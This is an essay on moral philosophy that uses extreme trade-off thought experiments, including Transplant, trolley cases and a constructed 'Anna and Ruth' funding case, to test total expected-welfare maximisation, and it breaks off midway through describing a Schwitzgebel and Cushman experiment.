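# Extreme trade-off cases as tests of total expected-welfare maximisation

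## Total expected welfare and the form of the objection

Total expected-welfare maximisation is the view that one ought to choose the act with the highest probability-weighted sum of everyone's welfare. Welfare is how well a life goes for the person living it. The view descends from the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, and many people reason in roughly this way when they ask which charity will do the most good with their money. Critics test the view with imagined choices in which a dreadful act has the highest sum. In Transplant, a much-discussed example, a surgeon can save five dying patients by killing a healthy patient for his organs. A case like this, in which a theory appears to require something so wrong that the theory must be false, is a *reductio case*.

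Total expected-welfare maximisation combines several claims that a person could accept or reject separately, and how much an extreme trade-off case can prove depends on what those claims are.

### The sum

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well. Some think it is pleasure and the absence of pain, others getting what one wants, and others a list of goods such as friendship and knowledge. Whichever account is right, adding up welfare requires only a number for each person in each outcome, on a scale that allows comparison between people. That scale is hard to establish. We can find out which of two things Jones prefers by seeing which she would choose, but her choices don't reveal whether she wants it more than Smith wants the opposite. Critics who use extreme cases can usually grant the numbers, since comparing five deaths with one does not require precise measurement.

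Suppose, then, that act *A* could lead to any of several outcomes. Write $p_j$ for the probability of outcome *j* if one does *A*, and $w_{ij}$ for the welfare of person *i* in that outcome. The expected total welfare of the act is

$$EW(A) = \sum_j p_j \sum_i w_{ij}$$

and the rule is to choose the act with the largest *EW*. The inner sum adds up everyone's welfare within one outcome. (The philosophers Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, reach the same total by multiplying each welfare level by the number of people who live at it, then adding.) The outer sum multiplies each total by the probability of its outcome and adds again.

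Suppose a health official can fund one of two programmes. A clinic would probably work, and if it did, it would give ten people 30 units of welfare each. An information campaign would probably fail, but if it worked, it would give 400 people 5 units each. Nobody else's welfare depends on the choice, so the official only needs to compare these gains.

| | If it works | If it fails | Expected gain |
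|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 10 × 30 = 300 (probability 0.9) | 0 (probability 0.1) | 270 |
| Campaign | 400 × 5 = 2,000 (probability 0.2) | 0 (probability 0.8) | 400 |

The rule implies that she ought to fund the campaign, even though it will most likely help nobody and would give anyone it did help at most a sixth of what each of the clinic's patients would gain.

Classic utilitarians judged an act by its actual results, whereas expected-welfare maximisation judges it by its expected results, given the probabilities when the agent acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* entry illustrates the problem with the older view using the example of Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home. The bus has a freak accident and the runaway dies. Alice did well given the probabilities when she bought the ticket, but judged by the actual results she acted wrongly, though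 some utilitarians soften this by calling it blameless wrongdoing. Extreme cases are harder to construct against the expected-welfare view, because a killing must look best beforehand on the probabilities the killer has, not just turn out well.

### Four assumptions

The same entry breaks classic utilitarianism into eleven claims, most pairs of which are logically independent, and notes that this leaves the theory open "to attack from many angles". *Utilitarianism and beyond*, a collection edited by Sen and Williams (1982), uses only three: welfare is all that matters in an outcome, one adds it up across people, and one judges acts by their outcomes. Applying the theory to gambles requires a fourth assumption, and a critic can reject any of the four. The health official's choice shows what each one does.

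*Welfarism* is the claim that only welfare counts. On this view, if the campaign worked by telling people a comforting lie, the lie would matter only insofar as it made somebody's life go better or worse. Sen and Williams object with the example of a man who does not want to read a certain book, and wants even more strongly that a certain woman not read it. If welfare is measured by strength of desire, his wish about her reading counts for more than his wish about his own. Yet only his own reading is his business, and a theory that considers only amounts of satisfied desire cannot take that into account.

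*Aggregation* is adding gains and losses across different people, so that many small ones can outweigh a large one. This is why 400 gains of 5 units count for more than ten gains of 30. Sen and Williams object that the adding loses track of who has what, and that individual people matter no more in it than individual petrol tanks do in a measurement of a country's fuel consumption.

Other ways of combining people's welfare into one ranking can give very different results when the number of people varies. Tarsney and Thomas imagine ten billion people, all at welfare 1. We could raise them all to 2, or leave them alone and create some number of new people at 1.5. Total welfare is higher with the new people once there are more than about 6.7 billion of them. Average welfare is always higher if we raise everyone to 2, because the average with the new people stays below 1.5. A critical-level view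 subtracts a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding. If that amount is 1.5, the new people make the world neither better nor worse. Prioritarians give extra weight to the badly off by applying a function to each person's welfare that flattens as welfare rises, then adding the results. Because they still add, enough small gains will outweigh a large one, so prioritarianism doesn't help a critic who objects to that.

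Valuing a gamble at exactly its probability-weighted average outcome is *risk neutrality*. Suppose the official is more cautious, and values each programme by the square root of the total gain. The clinic now scores 0.9 × √300, or about 15.6, and the campaign 0.2 × √2,000, or about 8.9, so she funds the clinic. Is she irrational? Not by the usual standards. The standard axioms of rational choice, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, are consistency conditions on preferences between gambles. As Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, points out, they require someone who cares only about saving lives, and who values every life equally, to maximise the expectation of *some* increasing function of lives saved. The function may bend as sharply as she likes in either direction. (If it levels off towards a ceiling, value is bounded, an idea with a literature of its own.)

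An older argument for risk neutrality is that, over an endless series of independent gambles, always choosing the one with the best average outcome is almost certain to do better than other policies. Nobody faces an endless series, and Tarsney reports a general consensus that the argument fails. He is also unhappy with how permissive the axioms are. They allow someone to pass up saving 1,000 lives for certain in favour of a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,001. Some decision theorists reply that ruling this out is a matter for ethics. If so, risk neutrality about welfare is a moral assumption, and a critic can reject it without giving up the axioms.

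The remaining claim is that the best act is *required whatever the means*. Suppose the official can run the campaign only by robbing a man, who will certainly lose 100 units of welfare. The campaign's expected gain drops from 400 to 300, which is still more than the clinic's 270, so the view requires her to rob him. The robbery counts only as a loss of 100, the same as if the wind had blown his money away.

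### Better outcomes and right acts

Someone could accept every number in that last calculation and still say that the official must not rob the man. This is possible because the theory combines a way of valuing states of affairs with an account of which acts are correct, two things that Sen and Williams separate. Welfarism, aggregation and risk neutrality together produce a ranking of prospects, but they do not by themselves determine which acts are correct. Someone who believes in side constraints, which are limits on what one may do to a person that hold even when crossing them would produce more good, can agree that the robbery would make the world better and deny that it is permissible.

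Some utilitarians have also loosened the link between maximising utility and acting rightly. Mill thought an act wrong only if it fails to maximise utility and its agent is liable to punishment for that, so an agent can do less than the best without doing wrong. Scalar consequentialists go further and only rank acts as better or worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on their view, giving $1,000 to charity is better than giving $100 and worse than giving $10,000, and there may be no further fact about whether it is right.

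This removes some of the objection to the word "required", but not all of it. A scalar consequentialist still has to rank the robbery above funding the clinic, and people who find the robbery outrageous are unlikely to be satisfied by hearing that it is only the better option. Critics also have to decide what they are objecting to. They may think the robbery makes the world worse in some way the sum misses, in which case the theory of value is wrong. Or they may think the robbery does make the world better, but the official is still not permitted to commit it.

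### The argument and its reverse

Set out in steps, the objection runs:

1. In case *C*, total expected-welfare maximisation requires act *A*.
2. Act *A* is wrong in case *C*.
3. So total expected-welfare maximisation is false.

If no act is both required and wrong, the conclusion follows, and a defender has to find fault with a premise. Häggqvist (2017), in *Thought Experiments, Formalization, and Disagreement*, classifies the ways people resist arguments of this kind, and his classification fits this one well. A defender can dispute the verdict, which means denying premise 2, or deny that the case is possible. A defender can also grant both the verdict and the possibility but argue that the case is irrelevant because the theory was never meant to cover it.

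He illustrates the difference between the first two with John Searle's Chinese Room, where a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in it by following a rulebook. Some critics dispute the verdict and hold that the room as a whole does understand Chinese. Daniel Dennett disputed the possibility of the case, arguing that a room that worked as stipulated could not answer as fast as stipulated.

Denials of possibility and relevance are objections to Premise 1, as is the claim that someone has got the sum wrong and *A* does not have the highest expected total. Of these, the appeal to relevance looks the least promising for a utilitarian. Häggqvist is right that many theories, in political philosophy for example, do not aim to hold in every possible world. But most consequentialists offer overall utility as the necessary and sufficient condition for an act to be right, and that condition has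 no exemption for strange circumstances. Denying relevance suits people who make a weaker claim, such as that maximising expected welfare is good advice for choosing between charities.

If both premises hold, the four assumptions cannot all be true, but we need the details of the case to tell which to reject. The robbery mainly tests whether the best act is required whatever the means. The choice between clinic and campaign involves no wrongdoing, so a critic who dislikes its result must reject aggregation or risk neutrality, and would need to change the numbers to find out which. Utilitarianism has developed in much this way, as successive objections have led some of its adherents to give up one of the original claims and keep the rest.

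There is also nothing to stop a defender from running the whole thing backwards:

1. Total expected-welfare maximisation is true.
2. In case *C*, it requires act *A*.
3. So act *A* is not wrong in case *C*.

This argument is just as valid. Logic establishes only that the theory, the calculation, and the verdict that *A* is wrong cannot all be true. A consistent person's probabilities for the three can therefore add up to at most 2. Someone certain of the calculation and 95 per cent sure that *A* is wrong can give the theory no more than 5 per cent. Someone equally certain of the calculation but 70 per cent sure of the theory can be at most 30 per cent sure that *A* is wrong. If confidence in the calculation falls to 80 per cent, the person who is 95 per cent sure that *A* is wrong can give the theory up to 25 per cent. Doubt about the calculation leaves room for more confidence in both the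 theory and the verdict, so a utilitarian has a motive to look for reasons to doubt it. It is harder to say where the initial confidence in a principle or a verdict ought to come from. The usual answer is reflective equilibrium, the practice of adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit.

Defenders who want to keep the whole theory have four general replies. They can *accommodate* the intuition by arguing that a utilitarian who knows how often people misjudge these things will follow the ordinary rules against killing and stealing, so the theory, properly applied, does not recommend *A*. They can *debunk* the intuition by tracing it to something that has little to do with moral truth, such as our habit of attending to one vivid victim and forgetting the many people who would benefit. They can *show that rivals fare no better*, which leaves both premises standing but removes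 the reason to switch to another theory. Or they can *accept* the verdict, deny premise 2, and argue that the theory's other merits justify doing so.

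## How an extreme case is built

Transplant grew out of a question the philosopher Philippa Foot raised in passing in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). When five patients each need a fifth of the dose that would save one other patient, doctors rightly give the drug to the five. Foot asked why, then, we may not kill people to get spare parts for those who need them. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson turned the question into a story about a surgeon in 1976 and retold it in *The Trolley Problem* (1985).

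In Thomson's later version, five patients will die today unless they get organs. Two need a lung each, two need a kidney each and one needs a heart. The surgeon is so skilled that the organs she transplants always take. A young man in excellent health, with the right blood type, has just come in for his yearly check-up. She asks for his organs and he politely declines. Everyone Thomson asked thought it would be wrong for her to operate anyway.

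An extreme case has a victim, people who benefit, a ratio between them, a causal link from harm to benefit, and *stipulations*, which are facts the writer fixes, such as "no one will ever find out". Most of these details serve a purpose, and the easiest way to find out what one does is to change it and leave the rest alone.

### Taking Transplant apart

Thomson's young man has no name, but *The Rights Objection* (2023), by MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell, calls him Chuck, and Nye's *On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants* (2014) makes him a child called Bugsy. A name doesn't change the total welfare, but it may affect our judgement. Suppose the surgeon draws lots among all the healthy people on the hospital's books and kills whoever is chosen. Nobody knows who the victim will be when she adopts the plan, yet it is about as repellent as before. Now suppose instead that the hospital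 closes a screening clinic and spends the money on transplants. Five patients live, and one person, whom nobody could ever identify, dies of a cancer that the clinic would have caught. The numbers are still five and one, but this looks like an ordinary budget decision. Picturing the victim makes us feel the wrong more sharply, but the lottery suggests that it isn't what makes the act wrong.

The people who benefit are easy to picture too, since each of the five lies in a bed and needs a particular organ. Replace them with 10,000 people whose risk of dying this year falls by 1 in 2,000 each. On average five people will survive who would otherwise have died, so the expected total is the same, but nobody will ever know which five. Much medical research helps people in this way. Spreading the benefit out gives the critic an advantage that a defender may call unfair, because one side of the choice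 now has a face and the other has none. Even in the original case, MacAskill and colleagues argue, attending more to the five may weaken our first reaction. (If we spread the benefit so thinly that each person merely avoids a dust speck in the eye, the case becomes a test of aggregation.)

The ratio of lives saved to lives taken determines how much can go wrong before the killing stops having the highest expected total. If every life counts equally and each transplant works with probability *p*, the surgeon saves 5*p* lives on average and takes one, so operating has the higher expected total only if *p* is above 0.2. Thomson's remark that the organs always take raises *p* to 1, which leaves a margin of four lives. Secrecy is a bigger problem. Suppose a leak would frighten people away from hospital and 1,000 of them would die as a result. If the chance of a leak is *q*, the expected loss is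 1,000*q* lives, which exceeds the margin once *q* passes 0.4 per cent. A surgeon who is 99.5 per cent sure of keeping the secret should therefore not operate, by the theory's own standard.

In a variant called Revised Transplant, there are a million people to save, so a leak that cost 1,000 lives would not change the result even if it were certain. A critic can therefore preserve the result either by adding stipulations or by raising the ratio of lives saved to lives lost. A higher ratio requires fewer stipulations about secrecy, but it is also hard to believe that one body could yield a million organs.

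Thomson was mainly interested in the causal link. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one. The numbers are the same as in Transplant, but most people reach the opposite verdict. In a survey by John Mikhail that Nye cites, 90 per cent of a diverse group of subjects thought it permissible to divert the trolley, and 92 per cent thought it wrong to perform the transplant. Total expected-welfare maximisation can't explain the difference, because the totals are equal.

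One explanation is that the surgeon uses the young man's death as a means, whereas the death of the person on the side track is a side effect. According to the doctrine of double effect, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy formulates it, we may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of achieving a good, even though we could not permissibly cause the same harm as a means to that good. Foot's test for telling the two apart is whether the agent needs the death. If the man on the side track survives, the driver doesn't go on to kill him, whereas someone who needed him dead would have to. Thomson's test is whether the agent could still have saved the five if the victim had vanished just before she began. The bystander could, by turning the trolley onto an empty track, but the surgeon would have no organs to transplant.

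Thomson found a problem with her own test. Suppose the side track loops back towards the five, so that only the body of the man on it would stop the trolley from reaching them. The bystander now needs the man there to save the five, yet Thomson thinks that an extra bit of track can't make a major moral difference and that the bystander may still turn the trolley. An example of Nye's raises the opposite problem. Suppose the only way to reach five drowning people in time is to drive over Bugsy. His death would be a side effect, but driving over him seems about as abhorrent as taking his organs. Since the numbers don't change, the causal link must have a good deal to do with our verdicts, but "means" and "side effect" describe it only roughly.

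The difference between killing and letting die does not fully explain why the surgeon must not operate. Thomson changes the case so that the five need organs because the surgeon herself poisoned them, hoping to inherit their money. She now repents. If she does nothing, she will have killed five people, and if she operates, she will have killed one. Thomson thinks she still must not operate.

The last part of an extreme case is its stipulations, which prevent the reader from escaping the choice. *Counterintuitive intuitions* (2006), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, points out some that Transplant needs, including that the recipients will end up healthy and that the source of the organs will stay secret. Because the expected-welfare view uses the surgeon's own probabilities, the case must also specify her evidence. MacAskill and colleagues find it hard to imagine how a doctor could be so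 certain that killing a patient would turn out for the best.

An author can reply by stipulating the evidence as well. This works as a matter of logic, but the further the surgeon's situation gets from any that we know, the less practice we have had at judging it. Sprigge (1965), in *A utilitarian reply to Dr. McCloskey*, held that the fanciful character of many such examples robs them of much of their force. (Eduardo Rivera-López's Moral Murderer, from 2012, is an attempt at a more effective counterexample.)

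### Cases aimed at different assumptions

Philosophers have combined the same parts in other ways, and the assumption a case tests depends on the parts it includes. In his lecture *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life* (1891), the American philosopher and psychologist William James imagined millions of people enjoying permanent happiness on the condition that one "lost soul on the far-off edge of things" leads a life of lonely torture. James thought that we would immediately feel how hideous it would be to enjoy happiness that we had knowingly accepted on such terms. The case involves no killing, and it does not test risk neutrality because it involves no gamble. It mostly tests aggregation, since it weighs one dreadful life against millions of happy ones.

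James used the example to argue that some of our moral feelings do not come from associating acts with pleasure and relief from pain, not to refute utilitarianism. Later in the same lecture he says that any desire "is imperative to the extent of its amount", a claim close to utilitarianism.

Robert Nozick's utility monster, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), tests aggregation by reversing James's case, in which one person suffers for the sake of millions. Here everyone suffers for the sake of one creature, which gains far more welfare from whatever we give up than we lose. If it gains 100 units for every unit we lose, each sacrifice raises the total, so the rule requires us to hand over everything we have, including our lives. On the total-welfare view, neither arrangement is objectionable as such, whereas a prioritarian can reject further sacrifices once the monster is well enough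 off.

The Australian philosopher H. J. McCloskey imagined the sheriff of a small town who can prevent riots, in which hundreds of people would die, only by framing an innocent man and executing him. J. J. C. Smart discusses the case in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973). In real life, Smart says, a utilitarian could usually point out that the fraud might come to light and that people would then lose respect for the law. The utilitarian could add that the sheriff is certain to kill the man but only believes that there will be a riot, but McCloskey can stipulate that the sheriff has first-rate evidence on such points. Smart was defending utilitarianism, but he concedes that a critic can always strengthen the story until the utilitarian has to admit that the sheriff must frame the man.

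The sheriff's act contains a wrong that the surgeon's doesn't, since he has an innocent man punished. Someone might think that undeserved punishment makes an outcome worse apart from any loss of welfare, in which case the mistake is welfarism. Or they might think that officials may not punish an innocent person even to get a better outcome. McCloskey (1965), in *A non-utilitarian approach to punishment*, concluded that utilitarianism, consistently interpreted, dictates unjust punishments, whether applied to single acts or to general rules.

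Foot's judge is in almost the same position. Rioters hold five hostages and will take their revenge unless the judge finds a culprit. The real culprit is unknown, so the judge can save the five only by framing someone. Foot chose five to match the case of a tram driver who must steer towards either five men or one. Perhaps what appals us is the corruption of justice, so she also replaces the judge with a private individual who kills an innocent person and passes him off as the criminal. We are still horrified. Since this version doesn't involve the courts, our horror is less likely to count against welfarism and more likely to count against the claim that the best act is required whatever the means. Foot's own solution is that the duty not to injure people is stronger than the duty to help them. The driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he should injure as few as possible,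 whereas the judge would have to injure one man to help others.

In Bernard Williams's best-known case, Jim is on a botanical expedition in South America when he arrives in a town square where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers as a warning to protesters. The captain offers to let Jim, as an honoured guest, shoot one of them, after which the rest will go free. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. The man Jim would kill is going to die anyway, so nobody is worse off if Jim accepts, and the case needs hardly any stipulations. The utilitarian answer is that Jim should accept, and Williams concludes that remoter effects could not change it. Jim's bad feelings afterwards count for little beside nineteen lives, and his situation is too unusual to set a precedent.

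Williams supposes that the utilitarian is probably right about Jim, but he objects to the reasoning. If outcomes are all that matter, Jim is as responsible for the deaths he fails to prevent as for any he causes, and his deepest commitments count only as one set of satisfactions among others. Jim's dilemma is not strictly a reductio, because Williams does not claim that the recommended act is wrong. He does think the utilitarian answer is wrong for George, a chemist who opposes chemical warfare and is under pressure to take a job researching it because a more zealous man will otherwise get it. Lenman (2004), in *Utilitarianism and Obviousness*, doubts even the more modest claim that utilitarianism makes the right answer look too obvious. He observes that a utilitarian can explain why it isn't obvious that Jim should shoot by admitting that utilitarianism itself isn't obvious.

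### The funding case

Foot also asked why we may not kill people in the interests of cancer research, or kill one man to make a serum from his body that would save several others. In a variation, someone lets a beggar starve because doctors need bodies for medical research. The good comes from the victim's body in the serum and beggar examples, but from the victim's money in a later case of Thomson's. According to Nye, she argued in 2008 that it is wrong to turn a trolley onto a bystander if you could turn it onto yourself, and compared this with stealing other people's money to give to Oxfam when you could send your own. She thought it wrong to make others bear the burden of your good deeds.

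Combining Foot's killing for research with Thomson's donation gives a nastier case than either. As in Transplant, there is a single victim, here called Ruth, but her organs are no use to anyone. A rich man who hates Ruth will give 50 million dollars to a medical research institute if she dies. Anna can kill Ruth and wants no fee, so she can't be condemned for greed. The institute will use the money to develop a treatment that saves 10,000 people who would otherwise die, at 5,000 dollars a life.

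Under the stipulations, the rich man will not give on any other terms, Anna has no other way to raise the money, and no other funder will step in if she refuses. Ruth will die painlessly, and her death will look natural. Nobody will find out, and the rich man will not ask for a second killing. Ruth has as much good life ahead of her as each of the people the treatment would save. The sum includes both her family's grief and the grief that 10,000 other families will escape. Anna has excellent evidence for all of this.

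That version is called Sure. In Likely, the research is on a disease that kills far more people. It has a 1 in 100 chance of success, which is likely only compared with the next version, and if it succeeds it will save 1 million lives. In Remote, the institute works on preventing a catastrophe that would wipe out humanity. The money has a one in a trillion (1 in $10^{12}$) chance of making the difference, and if it does it will secure $10^{16}$ future lives.

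Each payoff multiplied by its probability gives 10,000 expected lives saved. Ruth's death subtracts one, so the expected net gain is always 9,999 lives. If success saves *N* lives with probability *p* and the only loss is one death, the expected net gain is zero when $pN = 1$. The *break-even probability* is therefore $1/N$, below which killing her is no longer worthwhile.

| Version | Lives saved if it succeeds | Probability of success | Expected lives saved | Break-even probability |
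|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Likely | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Remote | $10^{16}$ | 1 in $10^{12}$ | 10,000 | 1 in $10^{16}$ |

If side effects of the killing cause *c* further deaths on average, the break-even probability rises to $(1+c)/N$. With 100 further deaths, it would be about 1 per cent in Sure and about 1 in $10^{14}$ in Remote, which is still a hundred times smaller than the probability stipulated in Remote.

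Smart had considered atrocities on a larger scale. He thought it would be right to bring misery and death to tens of millions now if we knew that this would save hundreds of millions from worse, and if there were no other way. But he added that we would have to be very sure, that large-scale predictions are impossible, and that atrocities brutalise the people who order them and carry them out. These are sensible warnings, but maximising expected welfare doesn't require us to be very sure. If 10 million people die in an attempt to save 100 million, the break-even probability is only 1 in 10. Including the harm from brutalisation raises that probability, and a larger benefit lowers it again.

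### Where the number in Remote comes from

The payoff in Remote is an estimate from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). The paper is about existential catastrophes, which would end intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently ruin its prospects. Bostrom follows the philosopher Derek Parfit in supposing that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and assumes that at least a billion people could live on it sustainably. A billion people for a billion years makes $10^{18}$ years of life, or $10^{16}$ lives of about a century each.

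Bostrom's most conservative estimate is $10^{16}$ future lives. If our descendants spread through the part of the universe that they could reach, he puts the lower bound at $10^{34}$ years of human life, or $10^{54}$ years if most future minds run on computer hardware instead of brains. Even using the smallest figure, he concludes that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point, or $10^{-8}$, is worth at least $10^{-8} \times 10^{16} = 10^8$ lives, which is a hundred times a million. Remote uses the same multiplication with a probability 10,000 times smaller.

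The multiplication depends on Bostrom's stated assumptions that a person's life usually has significant positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place or whether the person already exists. He also offers the priority of existential risk only as a rule of thumb, since there are clearly other moral ends, so the critic, not Bostrom, takes the step from his estimate to killing Ruth. Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that people have overestimated the value of reducing these risks. That matters a great deal for setting priorities but less for Remote, where a payoff a thousand times smaller would still give ten expected lives for one.

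The probability is less reliable than the payoff. In all three versions the stated probability is 10,000 times the break-even probability, so Anna's estimate could be too high by a factor of several thousand and the sum would still favour the killing. In Sure this margin is comfortable, because the sum would wrongly favour the killing only if she thought the treatment was certain to work when it really had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance. In Remote she would only have to mistake a chance of 1 in $10^{16}$ for 1 in $10^{12}$, and it is hard to see what evidence could tell those apart. Bostrom writes that most of the existential risk in the coming century may lie in speculative scenarios to which no rigorous method can assign precise probabilities.

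The murder itself may also change the risk. Bostrom thinks saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more through its effect on existential risk, for better or worse, than through the lives themselves. The same should be true of taking a life. If killing Ruth made the catastrophe more probable by 1 in $10^{12}$ through some other route, the whole gain would vanish, so the case needs a stipulation that it doesn't.

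### Three versions with the same total

Someone who follows the rule must treat the three versions alike because their expected totals are the same, but many people will not. In Sure, Ruth's death certainly saves 10,000 people, so anyone who condemns the killing must object either to the means or to adding up lives across people. In Likely, there is a 99 per cent chance that Ruth dies for nothing, and in Remote this is almost certain. Someone who killed a billion people on Remote's terms, one after another, would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of achieving anything, yet the rule would favour each killing.

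We can check how much of this is due to risk neutrality by making Anna as cautious as the health official who preferred the clinic. Suppose she values the lives saved at the square root of their number and counts Ruth's death as a loss of 1. Sure then scores 100, Likely scores 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, and Remote scores $10^{-12} \times 10^8 = 0.0001$. Anna would still kill Ruth in Sure and Likely but not in Remote, so giving up risk neutrality because of Remote does not by itself change what she does in Sure.

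Remote also differs from the other cases because most of the $10^{16}$ people in it will never exist if the catastrophe happens, whereas the patients in Sure are alive, or will be, whatever Anna decides. A person might refuse to kill Ruth for the people in Remote on the ground that nobody is harmed by never being born. Smart replies to those who discount future people because they will only *probably* exist. He says that before using a strange island for bomb tests, we would surely take into account a population that probably lived there. But whether the islanders exist doesn't depend on our decision, so the analogy addresses the doubt about probability but not the doubt about possible people. A critic who wants to test only risk neutrality should use Likely, or a version of it with different numbers, and leave out possible people.

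### What the payment changes

In Transplant, only certain injuries to the young man will produce organs, so breaking his legs would help nobody. A case that uses money does not have this limit. Ruth's death is connected to the treatment only because a man will pay Anna to kill her, and that money will buy the treatment. He could equally well pay Anna to blind Ruth or frame her for murder. Any harm that someone will pay for can replace the killing, and the rest of the story need not change.

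The rule also gives every harm a price. If saving a life costs 5,000 dollars, then, ignoring side effects, the rule favours a killing whenever someone offers more than 5,000 dollars for it. If a day of torture is a fiftieth as bad as a death, its price is a little over 100 dollars. Research that makes saving lives cheaper would lower these prices and so make Ruth less safe.

Foot made a similar point about threats. If it were our duty to torture one person because a tyrant would otherwise torture five, then anyone who wanted us to do wrong would only have to threaten to do something worse, and we would be "hopelessly in the power of bad men". A man with money can offer a donation instead of making a threat. Williams's objection to Jim's position applies to Anna's too, since what she ought to do now depends on the projects of a man she may well despise.

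It is also harder to say in what sense Anna would be using Ruth. By Foot's test, Anna clearly needs Ruth's death, since she would have to try again if Ruth survived the first attempt. By Thomson's test, the answer depends on what the rich man is paying for. If he only wants Ruth gone, he would have given the money even if she had vanished the day before, so Anna could have funded the research without her and does not count as using her. If he is paying for the killing itself, Anna does count as using her. It would be odd if the wrongness of the killing depended on how he worded his offer, which is another reason to doubt Thomson's test.

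The payment also creates a problem for the critic. The surgeon has no substitute for the young man's organs, but Anna needs money, and nearly every way of getting money is better than murder. The critic therefore has to stipulate that she has no other way to get it. This is easy to believe at 50 million dollars, because few people could raise that much by any means. It is harder to believe at 50,000 dollars, which would save only ten people, because Anna could probably get a loan.

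## What a judgement about an extreme case can prove

Critics who judge that Anna must not kill Ruth are usually more confident in that judgement than in any general theory of ethics, so they reject total expected-welfare maximisation. Its defenders reply that the critics are not justified in being so confident.

Someone who judges that Anna must not kill Ruth has at least one good reason to start out surer of that judgement than of total expected-welfare maximisation. The theory combines four claims, and nobody can consistently be more confident of all four together than of the one they are least sure of. If she is 90 per cent sure of each claim, and her doubts about them are independent, she should be only about 66 per cent sure of the theory. Her doubts may not be independent, since one thought, such as that everyone's welfare matters equally, might support several of the claims. Even then,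 she should be no more than 90 per cent sure of the theory, whereas she may be 99 per cent sure that Anna must not kill Ruth, because that is a single claim.

### Refusing to argue

Some philosophers think it is a mistake even to compare the two. In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe discussed arranging for a court to execute an innocent man, as McCloskey's sheriff does. She wrote of anyone who thinks in advance that this might be an open question: "I do not want to argue with him; he shows a corrupt mind." But she allowed that someone who wavers when he actually faces the choice is only a normally tempted human being.

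Her reason is that a strict prohibition is meant to keep you from being tempted by fear or hope of consequences. She took Hebrew and Christian ethics to forbid some acts whatever the consequences, such as killing the innocent for any purpose, however good. On this view, a person who reconsiders whenever the stakes rise doesn't really accept the prohibition, and Anna shows that she doesn't accept it by doing the sum at all.

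Anscombe also argued that punishing a man for something he is known not to have done is a paradigm of injustice, so anyone who disputes that it is unjust is only pretending not to know what the word means. A utilitarian can accept this and still ask whether we ought sometimes to act unjustly. Anscombe agreed that this question makes sense, but thought a full answer would need an account of human flourishing, which philosophers did not have. Her argument therefore establishes that the act is unjust, but she relied on her refusal to argue for the further claim that we ought never to do it.

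There is much to be said for the refusal to argue as a policy for living. Most of us would think less of a man who worked out the price at which he would sell his daughter, even if he then turned down the offer. But the refusal is a weaker reason to reject a theory, because a utilitarian could also refuse to argue with anyone who would let 10,000 patients die for the sake of one woman. Anscombe might answer that only one of them is contemplating murder, but they disagree about how much that matters.

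### Weighing cases against principles

In reflective equilibrium, a method that goes back to the philosopher John Rawls, we look for principles that are plausible in themselves and explain our judgements about particular cases. When a principle and a judgement conflict, we may revise either one, so the two sides can discuss which to revise.

Total expected-welfare maximisation explains the judgements that doctors should give a scarce drug to the five patients who each need a little of it and that the health official should fund the campaign. It conflicts with the judgements that the surgeon must not take the young man's organs and that Anna must not kill Ruth. We could keep the theory and give up the last two judgements. Or we could add a side constraint against killing, which preserves all four, but then we have to say exactly what the constraint forbids, and Thomson's looping track case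 shows how hard that is. The method has no formula for trading simplicity against fit with our judgements, so two careful people may reach different conclusions.

A verdict about an extreme case is evidence that other considerations can outweigh. Brun (2017), in *Thought Experiments in Ethics*, divides a thought experiment into a core, in which we imagine a scenario and reach a result, and an extension, in which we use that result as a premise in an argument about something else. For example, "Anna must not kill Ruth" is the result of the core, while "So the theory is false" belongs to the extension and depends on further assumptions. In Brun's view, the results of thought experiments do not by themselves settle what we are justified in believing, and we may reject them.

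In the *wide* version of reflective equilibrium, our principles and judgements must also fit our other beliefs, including what psychologists tell us about how people form moral judgements. This requirement makes debunking arguments relevant.

### Explaining the verdict away

A debunking argument against the critic runs as follows:

1. The judgement that Anna must not kill Ruth comes from process *P*.
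2. *P* is unreliable in cases like this one.
3. So the judgement gives us little reason to think that killing Ruth is wrong.

Defenders of the argument often leave out another premise it needs, which is that nothing else supports the judgement. If I learn that my clock has stopped, I should give up my belief about the time only if I haven't also checked my phone.

Calling *P* unreliable here means that it would probably have produced the same reaction if the killing had been right. Suppose someone is 70 per cent sure of the theory before she hears about Ruth. Assume that if the theory is false, the killing is wrong and has a 95 per cent chance of striking her as wrong. If the theory is true and her reactions are reliable, that chance might be only 5 per cent, and her horror should reduce her confidence in the theory to about 11 per cent. But if her upbringing would have left her horrified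 80 per cent of the time even if the killing was right, her confidence should fall only to about 66 per cent. The dispute is over whether the 5 or the 80 per cent figure is nearer the truth, and so over what *P* is.

*Vividness* may distort the judgement, since Ruth is a particular woman and the 10,000 patients are a number. *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) reports a relevant online experiment with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy, 94 per cent of whom had PhDs, and 921 people who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar, on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). In Switch, someone diverts the boxcar onto a side track, where it kills one person. Half the participants also rated Push, in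 which someone pushes a hiker into its path, and the other half rated Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path.

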